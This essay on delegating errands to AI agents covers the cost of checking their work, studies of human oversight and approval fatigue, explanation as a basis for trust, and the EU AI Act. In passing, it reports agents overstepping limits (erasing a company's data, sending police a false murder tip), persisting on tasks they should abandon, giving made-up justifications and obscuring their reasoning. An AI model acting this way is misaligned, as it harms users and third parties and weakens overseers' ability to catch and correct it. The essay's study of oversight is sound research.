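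The flight agent differs from an estate agent in its motives. An estate agent shades his advice because he gains by it, so the seller can get better advice by changing how she pays him. The flight agent earns nothing, whichever flight it books. Training influences its behaviour partly as pay influences a person's, since a developer adjusts the model towards responses that score well. If finishing a task scores better than giving up on it, the model may learn to finish tasks that it should have abandoned. This could explain what Anthropic calls persistence, though other explanations are possible. Anthropic told reporters that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to changing a commission. A company that builds an agent may also have its own aims, such as selling seats on a partner airline, in which case the agent serves two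 principals, the company and the traveller.

Even with no conflict of interest, the traveller and the agent could still book the wrong flight because each lacks information the other has. The agent has found a flight that would give her three more hours of sleep if she left her bag behind. She doesn't know about that flight, and the agent has no information that she would gladly make the trade.

The traveller can't sue the agent for neglecting her interests, as she might sue a human representative, but she can have a much fuller record of its work than most employers have of a human assistant's. The scaffold can store a complete trace of the run, which in this case shows the 09:40 and both its prices at the third step. Reading the trace of a five-step errand takes a minute or two. The trace of a 200-step errand, with the contents of dozens of web pages, might take longer to read than the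 errand itself would take to do.

### When delegating and checking are worth the cost

The traveller used an agent to save time, and every minute she spends checking its work reduces that saving. How much checking makes sense depends on how much she could gain or lose. From here on, let p be the chance that the whole errand succeeds, rather than a single step. Let B be what the traveller gains if it succeeds and L what she loses if it fails, both compared with changing the flight herself.

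If she delegates and never checks, she gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On average she gets pB − (1 − p)L. This is more than zero when

p > L / (L + B)

Suppose the errand would take her 40 minutes and she values her time at €30 an hour, so B is €20. If fixing a wrong booking would cost her €180, the threshold is 180/200, or 90 per cent. She gains an average of €10 per errand with an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and loses an average of €10 with one that succeeds 85 per cent of the time. If she asks only for a list of flights, a failure might waste €5 of her time, so delegating is worthwhile as long as the agent succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. METR's advice not to automate critical work below 98 per cent reliability corresponds to a failure that costs 49 times what a success gains.

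Under this rule, if an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes, delegating a five-step errand is worthwhile when the loss from failure is less than about nine times the gain from success. That limit falls to 3.6 times the gain for 12 steps and 0.6 times for 50 steps, so the traveller should delegate a 50-step errand only if she has less to lose than to gain. Longer errands usually save more time, which increases the gain, but they often put more money and files at risk.

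The traveller has to guess p and L. If she believes that her agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the true figure is 85, she expects to gain €10 per errand but loses €10 on average. The difference is one way to measure badly calibrated trust in money. L is an average over many kinds of failure, and rare disasters can dominate it. If one errand in a thousand ended in a loss of €20,000, that alone would cost €20 per errand and cancel the entire gain. Some of the loss may also fall on other people, so someone who counts only her own losses will delegate too much. If anyone had followed up the false murder tip, Anthropic's test would have harmed detectives and a grieving family.

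Now suppose she checks every run. The check costs her c each time, whether or not there is anything wrong, and she catches a share d of the failures, where d is her detection rate. If a caught error avoids the whole loss, checking saves her (1 − p) × d × L on average, and it pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

With the agent that succeeds 85 per cent of the time, a traveller who catches half the failures saves an average of 0.15 × 0.5 × €180, or €13.50, per errand. A ten-minute check costs her €5, so it is clearly worth making, but delegating may still not be worthwhile. The table gives her average result per errand, assuming that when she catches an error she changes the flight herself and neither gains nor loses.

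| How she checks | Gain from successes | Loss from failures she misses | Cost of checking | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | €17.00 | €27.00 | €0 | −€10.00 |
| 10 minutes, catches half | €17.00 | €13.50 | €5.00 | −€1.50 |
| 10 minutes, catches 80% | €17.00 | €5.40 | €5.00 | +€6.60 |
| 4 minutes, catches half | €17.00 | €13.50 | €2.00 | +€1.50 |

A traveller who catches half the failures in ten minutes would do better to change the flight herself. Delegating to the same agent would be worthwhile if she caught more of the failures or needed less time to look for them. An explanation can help with either. If the agent wrote above the "Approve" button that it had ruled out the 09:40 to keep her bag, she could spot within seconds a choice she would have made differently. A convincing but wrong explanation could instead lower d, so researchers have to measure whether explanations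 help.

Checking helps most when it comes before an action that can't be undone. Anthropic caught the false tip only after the police had had it for 72 days. The students who used OpenClaw seem to have recognized this, since 15 of the 20 asked for better previews before actions and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts.

Asking the traveller to approve every step would take too long. At half a minute each, 50 approvals would take 25 minutes of the traveller's time, worth €12.50. *Assistant or Actor?* cites a principle that Eric Horvitz proposed in 1999, that an automated assistant should weigh the expected loss from acting against the expected loss from deferring to the user. By that standard, the flight agent should search without asking and get approval before it pays.

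Checking agents becomes less worthwhile as they improve. If an agent succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the ten-minute check that catches half the failures would still cost €5 but save only €1.80 on average. The traveller would be right to stop checking, even though one errand in fifty would still go wrong.

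## How people's trust and checking change with use

People who stop checking a reliable AI agent may be making a sensible choice, provided they stop for the right tasks and start again when something changes. Surveys ask people what they would leave to an agent, but usage logs and experiments often show them doing something quite different once they have one.

### What people say they would hand over

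Most people say they would delegate very little to an AI agent. In October 2026 the market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults whether they would consider using a personal AI agent. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26 per cent said yes, 51 per cent said no, and the rest were unsure. Conjointly also asked which of ten everyday tasks people would let an agent do without checking with them first. Half would allow none. A quarter would let an agent add items to a shopping list and 17 per cent would let it reserve a restaurant table, but only 8 per cent would let it book flights or a holiday. Americans were somewhat more willing. Of 1,385 who answered the same questions, 32 per cent would consider using an agent and 40 per cent would allow it none of the tasks.

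The answers mostly depend on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong flight, for example, is harder to undo than a wrong item on a shopping list. But many respondents had presumably never used an agent, so they were predicting how they would behave with one.

Some companies already let AI agents change live systems, such as the software behind a website, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of readers of the technology news site VentureBeat. In August 2026, 32 per cent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let agents make some of these changes after automated tests alone. The headline figure for trust also includes those building towards this within a year, and it fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. Over the same month, the share who expected to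 keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

A drop that large in one month calls for some caution, because only 140 people answered in August, they had chosen to take part, and they were not the same people as in July. More of them than in July had the final say over buying AI, but the share also fell within that group, from 88 to 61 per cent, so the change in seniority does not explain the drop. Plumb does not identify a cause. One possible cause is bad experience with automated tests, since 61 per cent of those who test before release said that an agent or another language-model feature had passed their tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers.

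### What users do as they gain experience

People who use agents regularly grant them far more freedom than the Australian survey suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40 per cent, a level users reached after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

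Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

One explanation for the rise in automatic approval is complacency, automation researchers' term for people monitoring a system less because it performs reliably. The crew of the Royal Majesty, who did not notice that their ship was off course until it ran aground, are an extreme case. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. They let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every small action. The Decoder points out that both interruption rates are low, and that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

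The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn the approval prompts off, they can stop the agent only by interrupting, so they could interrupt more often even while watching less closely. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. The Decoder reports that 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. People who dislike Claude Code presumably stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

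People may intervene less because the agent has become more reliable, and not only out of complacency. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop could therefore reflect calibrated trust. On the service through which other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. This is probably true, but it means that people supervise least closely where the agent has the most chances to go wrong.

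None of these logs can separate complacency from good supervision, because they don't record which actions were mistakes. Someone has to know where the errors are and count the ones people catch.

### Approving one action after another

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 per cent of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejecting 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

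A high approval rate doesn't show that users are inattentive, because if 97 per cent of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 per cent of them. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, but few have a preference about routine commands such as listing the files in a folder. The difference between plans and commands is consistent with how users divide the work with the agent. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

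To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

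The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage than an ordinary developer would. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the only problem, because more than four in five testers approved the command even when it came early.

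An automated check, in which a second model reviews each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making this check the default, and it benefits commercially when customers let its agent work longer without stopping. The company was more guarded in an earlier post, where it warned that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Many users had stopped reviewing anyway, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

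### Missing errors in finished work

People might do better when they have time to examine a finished piece of work than when a permission prompt requires a quick decision about one command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew basic Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

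Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The study software ran automatic tests on every program. Programs with silent defects passed, while those with visible failures did not, and participants saw a comment explaining what was wrong with the failed programs. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed, but the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing did not guarantee a correct program.

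In one task, the agent wrote a program to add up what each gym member owed, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total would not be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 per cent. There is no comparable figure for the visible failures, because nobody could finish a task without getting past them. By tracing what each participant did, Dissanayake and colleagues could see where the checking of silent defects stopped:

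| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a particular requirement, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
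| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few people skipped checking, but in 29 of the 43 failures the participant never tested any specific requirement of the task. Several of these participants asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong.

Participants who missed a defect were usually still confident in the program, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, a difference too small to be much use as a warning. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer when they fixed the defect, an average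 of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Results also depended heavily on the defect, as 75 per cent of participants fixed the refund error but only 8 per cent fixed one that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore applies to these six defects and should not be taken as a general human detection rate.

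Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for complacency. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work until it seemed to be doing a good job and then becoming "mindless". Another said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants who met a silent defect immediately after a visible failure fixed 12 of 24. When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If that result holds up, a single success is enough to undo the caution that a failure produces. The researchers call the result suggestive. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants as a whole did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

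The change between rounds is based on more people and is in the opposite direction. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had really performed. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent after it. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they were more likely to understand what they saw. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. Few users of a real agent get such feedback, because an unnoticed error looks the same as a success.

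### Expertise and the cost of staying involved

If people miss errors because they don't know what to test, experts should have an advantage. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use the same agent on the same task while thinking aloud. The task, taken from a hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants had 30 minutes to do what job applicants had been given several days for.

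The instructions stated that the data contained no record of who had left. Anyone building the model therefore had to invent a substitute label, and the agent tended to do this badly. For example, it might label employees who worked long hours as likely to leave, then use working hours to predict that label. Such a model appears to be more than 90 per cent accurate, but it has learned only the agent's own rule and nothing about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a model, 11 had one with this flaw. None of the 11 noticed it, including four whom the researchers counted as experts because they had rated their own data-science skills and experience highly.

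The experts understood their work better on average. Asked afterwards how their model worked and what was missing from the data, they scored 51 per cent and the novices 22 per cent. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had passed the whole job to a group of agents and ran out of time before he could look at the result. How people worked mattered more than their expertise, and staying involved slowed them down. The seven participants who understood their work best had completed 30 per cent of what the task required, against 76 per cent for the others. One data scientist understood everything but had finished an eighth of the task, while two designers handed in complete work and could explain none of it. With several days instead of half an hour, the experts might have finished the task and understood their work.

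Ma and colleagues asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI with data-science work. Those who trusted it more were more confident in their results and more satisfied, but their results were no better. Trust was also a poor predictor of how much participants relied on AI. The designer with the lowest trust score said she felt "uncomfortable asking AI to do it", but she delegated most of the work because she lacked the knowledge to do it herself.

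People's descriptions of their own habits were unreliable too. Participants first rated how involved they usually stay on a five-point scale, from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything themselves, and the researchers later rated each session on the same scale. Of the 12 novices, seven had claimed more involvement than they showed and none had claimed less. The two ratings are not quite comparable, because participants were describing their ordinary work and not an unfamiliar test. Still, the result suggests caution about the half of Australians who say they would not let an agent do anything unchecked.

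In Anthropic's usage data, each instruction from an apparent expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. This can be consistent with the finding that experts delegate less, because an expert can write a fuller instruction and so hand over more of the execution while keeping the important decisions. The measure of success could also miss silent defects of the kind that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. A model judged each session from its transcript, and the strictest standard required some firm sign of success, such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. Work with a silent defect could have both.

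### Rules of thumb for when to trust an agent

Developers who use agents every day can't check everything, so they have developed shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 from a single company. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by listing files it must never delete, breaking large jobs into small ones and working out a plan with it. One said he had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely to itself. They rarely watched the agent work, and most looked at its reasoning trace only when something seemed wrong, such as when a run took unusually long.

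When the work came back, they relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan was good, the work is probably good.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look over the result or the agent's summary will show up any problems.
- On unfamiliar ground, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Each of these saves a lot of time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. A developer who sends code back for a correction has to review all of it again, because the agent may have changed other parts. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes he needed only for a demonstration, while another read and approved every line that would join a larger system.

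But the rules tend to fail in the same places as the agent. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed its tests. A plan can leave out the one decision that matters, as the flight agent's would if it included only finding the best fare on Friday morning. Even careful reading may not be enough. Two designers in Ma and colleagues' study read the agent's output closely, one of them almost line by line, and both finished with work that scored only 38 per cent for validity.

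The last rule is the most worrying because people who follow it trust the agent most where they are least able to catch its errors. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Some developers asked two different agents the same question and felt safer when the answers agreed. This check helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two models trained on similar text may well make some of the same ones.

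These interviews are more than a year old, and the developers mostly gave their agents small jobs. Agents now do much longer jobs, which leave more to review and make the shortcuts more tempting.

### Whether agents erode the ability to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem will get worse with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. A person who supervises a machine has to take over when it fails, which requires skill and a grasp of the situation. People maintain both by doing the work that the machine now does. Someone who has booked her own flights for years knows that a cheap fare may not include a bag, but after five years of leaving the booking to an agent, she may no longer think to check. As agents improve,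 people get less practice, and the failures that remain are rare and difficult.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often train models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by how often users object. A tired overseer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, then even without meaning to, they will end up with agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to examine critically.

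Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise during the run. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The first point is fair, but the second is a prediction, and their position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new data.

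The evidence for the argument is strongest over short periods. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and professionals who delegated more understood less of the work they had just handed in. But poor understanding could be partly a cause of the delegation, since people who don't understand a task have more reason to delegate it.

None of these studies measured whether months of delegation erode people's skills. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that her coding was "getting rusty", but that is a single impression. Frequent users of agents did not miss more defects in the experiment, which is some evidence against serious damage from heavy use. But with 36 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with. The improvement between rounds shows that checking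 can recover quickly when people find out what they missed.

Low detection rates do not by themselves show that people's checking has declined with use, because people are poor at some kinds of checking even without an agent. Ma and colleagues also gave their 20 professionals a flawed analysis to review unaided. None of them noticed that its text discussed what a negative correlation would mean, even though the results above it showed practically no correlation.

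A proper test would measure how well the same people review work unaided before and after months of delegating, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors in agents' work and record whether the overseer catches them, which could supply part of the data. They acknowledge that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

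## Why explanation is proposed as a basis for trust, and what else could serve

Explanation is attractive as a basis for trust mainly because someone who can see an agent's reasons can check only the doubtful decisions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had checked the agent's work but had not tested the requirement it got wrong. With a note that the gym program skipped refunds, they would have known where to look.

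### From reasons to reliance

The proposal has five steps. The agent gives reasons for what it does, the person understands them, and she gets better at predicting when the agent will fail. She then adjusts her trust to those predictions and relies on the agent in the right cases. Each step depends on an assumption that could turn out false on the flight errand:

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
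|---|---|---|
| The agent gives reasons | The reasons match what drove its choice | It writes that it chose the 06:15 to keep the bag, but it would have taken any flight within the price limit |
| The traveller understands them | They are short and plain enough for her to take in | The reasons are buried in forty lines of fare codes |
| She predicts failures better | The reasons apply beyond this case, and she can recognise a bad one | She learns that the agent looks after bags, but on her next trip it gives up her seat reservation |
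| Her trust follows her predictions | She responds to the content of the reasons and not to their style | A confident, friendly paragraph reassures her |
| Her reliance follows her trust | She has the time and skill to do something else | It is nearly midnight, and she presses "Approve" despite her doubts |

If each assumption held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only about a third.

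An explanation's style can easily influence people more than its content. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation, even if it doesn't identify what the recommendation was based on. A language model can also produce a warm or confident tone whether or not it is competent at the task. Mirsky and colleagues want designers to aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it leads the traveller to refuse a bad booking, even though she accepts less of the agent's work.

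An agent's steps seem more useful to people who know the job. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers used displays of the aircraft relevant to an agent's decisions to judge whether it had identified the right ones and whether its plans suited them. They often found that the agents fell short of good controlling and set their trust accordingly. A controller can notice a missing aircraft because she would have considered it herself, whereas a traveller may not know enough about fare rules to notice a missing fee.

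### A classifier that recognised snow

Lee and See included a machine's methods among the things that trust can rest on. The best-known case for explaining machine-learning systems' decisions came later, in *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). The paper introduced LIME, a method that scores how much each word or patch of an image contributed to a single prediction by a classifier.

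One of their classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on web pages about the same two subjects, it was right only 57.3 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

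Ribeiro and colleagues then trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words. It did worse on the original test, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69 per cent. Anyone who chose by the original test score would have picked the worse classifier. The researchers recruited people online who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw up to six documents, with both classifiers' explanations side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose the better one, particularly when LIME supplied the explanations and a program picked a varied set of documents.

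In a well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two were a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with explanations of the predictions and answered again.

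| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped the students understand the classifier, and as they understood it better, they trusted it less. But at least one student must have known about the snow and trusted the classifier anyway, since three still trusted it at the end and only two failed to mention the snow.

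No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. A bigger limitation is that the students saw only a bad classifier, because explanations that made people suspicious of everything would have produced the same fall in trust. The experiment with the discussion groups is stronger evidence of discernment because people had to tell a better classifier from a worse one, although they never had to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

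Explaining an agent's decision also differs greatly from explaining a classifier's. People can easily see that a classifier should not identify a wolf by the snow around it, but they may need to know a concert hall to judge whether an agent was right to reject it. LIME scores parts of the input by altering them and recording how the prediction changes, whereas an agent's stated reasons usually come from the same model that made the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues could also test LIME on classifiers that used no more than ten words for any prediction, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. Researchers seldom know the correct explanation for a large language model's output, so they can seldom run the same test.

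### How the idea reached agents

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), OpenAI researchers Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues list making an agent's activity legible as one of seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. They argue that a user who knows what an agent is doing and why can more easily notice a mistake and intervene. They add that showing people the agent's reasoning "instills trust when deserved". Language models make this convenient because they can write out their reasoning in ordinary language.

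Shavit and colleagues had doubts about how far to rely on an agent's explanations. Early research had found that models did not always use the reasoning they wrote down. Agents could also produce thousands of words for each action, and a model asked to justify an action afterwards was likely to make up a reason. They therefore also recommended keeping a ledger of the agent's actions, which lets users review far more actions than they could approve one by one.

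Users now have less access to a model's reasoning than the proposal assumed. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that people tend to see only a sanitised summary of the reasoning trace. Even the full trace may become less informative. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, The Information reported that OpenAI had partly developed its Astra model with a technique that can make a model more capable but obscure its reasoning.

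Explanation has also become a standard part of advice to organisations. In *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) reviewed 180 studies and made explainability one pillar of a framework for managing trust, risk and security. They found that none of ten earlier surveys of systems built from language-model agents had addressed explainability. They also point out that a model's output is partly random, which makes its decisions harder to trace and repeat. This makes understanding a weaker basis for prediction, because the reasons for one run may not apply to the next run of the same task.

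In *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents*, a 2026 article on the World Economic Forum's website, Bartoletti and Dawson make a similar case to business leaders. They argue that trust lasts when people can understand, anticipate and criticise what an agent does, and that trust gained by mirroring people's emotions is fragile. They recommend a design that begins with legible reasoning and includes clear limits on the agent's powers, openness about its goals and an easy way to override it. Both work for the technology company Wipro, and they offer this as a design philosophy, without experimental evidence. The OpenAI paper and the TRiSM review don't test whether seeing an agent's reasoning improves people's judgement either.

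### What else explanations are good for

Apart from any effect on trust, an explanation can help someone correct a system. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no training in machine learning to mark words that the worse of their two religion classifiers should ignore. Each round averaged about 3.6 minutes, and after three rounds the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

A person may correct an agent that has made no error. The traveller might tell it to take the 09:40 because she cares more about sleep than about her bag. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people can legitimately rank values differently, so a disagreement does not show that anyone is mistaken. This seems to me the strongest argument for explanation, because it would hold even for an agent that never made a factual mistake.

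Some people need an explanation even though they never decided to rely on the agent. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, and it rejects a woman because it misclassifies a year of illness as idleness. Her trust in the agent doesn't affect the result, but she needs to know the reason for the rejection so that she can dispute it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing if they don't know how a system reached them.

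Explanations can also help establish who is responsible. If the agent books the wrong flight, the cause might be the traveller's instruction, a misleading page on the airline's website or the model's own mistake. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs to show who uses agents, where and why. A log would show that the agent opened the baggage rules before it paid, but people might also need the agent's reasons to tell whether it misunderstood the rules or disregarded them.

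None of these uses requires the person to become better at predicting failures, so they avoid some of the weakest steps in the argument from explanation to reliance. But the reasons given must still be true. If the company wrongly tells the job applicant that she was rejected for lack of experience, she will dispute the wrong thing. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence about why the agent acted as it did. The company could test the explanation about the missing year by running her application again with the year filled in.

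### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both explanation and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applications would probably count as high-risk, but one that books halls for a choir probably would not.

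The act puts duties on providers, who develop systems or have them developed, and on deployers, who use them. Under Article 13, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* gives it, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people overseeing the system must be in a position to do:

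- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

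Article 14 overlaps with much of the argument for explanation, and also requires that people be able to intervene. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. In Anthropic's test, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and even people who know about automation bias might do the same at their fiftieth prompt. A stop button would also have been of little use at PocketOS, where the agent erased the data in nine seconds.

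Neither article applies yet. The act was originally due to apply in full by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

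The act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is not in the chapter whose requirements the EU postponed, but the list of postponed sections in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* indicates that they include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The right may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

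A more modest duty already applies to ordinary agents. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* states that providers must design chatbots, agents and avatars so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. Under it, the hall's manager would know that an agent had sent the choir's enquiry, but not why it chose his hall.

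### Track record and testing

Even without explanations, the traveller could delegate with more confidence if she knew how often the agent succeeds, if its failures cost less, or if someone else had to pay for them.

People often trust things they can't explain because those things have worked before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. A track record is easy to interpret, and it shows whether the agent gets the job done, which is what the user most wants to know.

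It takes a long record to support much confidence, however. If an agent fails at a rate q, and its runs are independent, the chance that it completes n runs without a failure is

(1 − q)^n

The choir treasurer's agent has booked six halls without trouble. Even an agent that failed 39 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of doing that, so by the usual statistical standard she can only rule out failure rates above 39 per cent. Ruling out rates above 10 per cent would take 29 successes in a row, and rates above 2 per cent would take 149, which is more halls than a small choir will ever book.

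A developer can run thousands of tests, but they help only if they resemble the user's tasks. The religion classifier scored 94 per cent on messages from the same discussion groups, but that score was almost no guide to its performance on web pages. The treasurer's record has the same weakness if all six bookings were for rehearsals and the seventh is for a concert with an orchestra. The developer may also replace the model between bookings. If the treasurer never noticed that the agent overpaid for two of the halls, she has counted two failures as successes.

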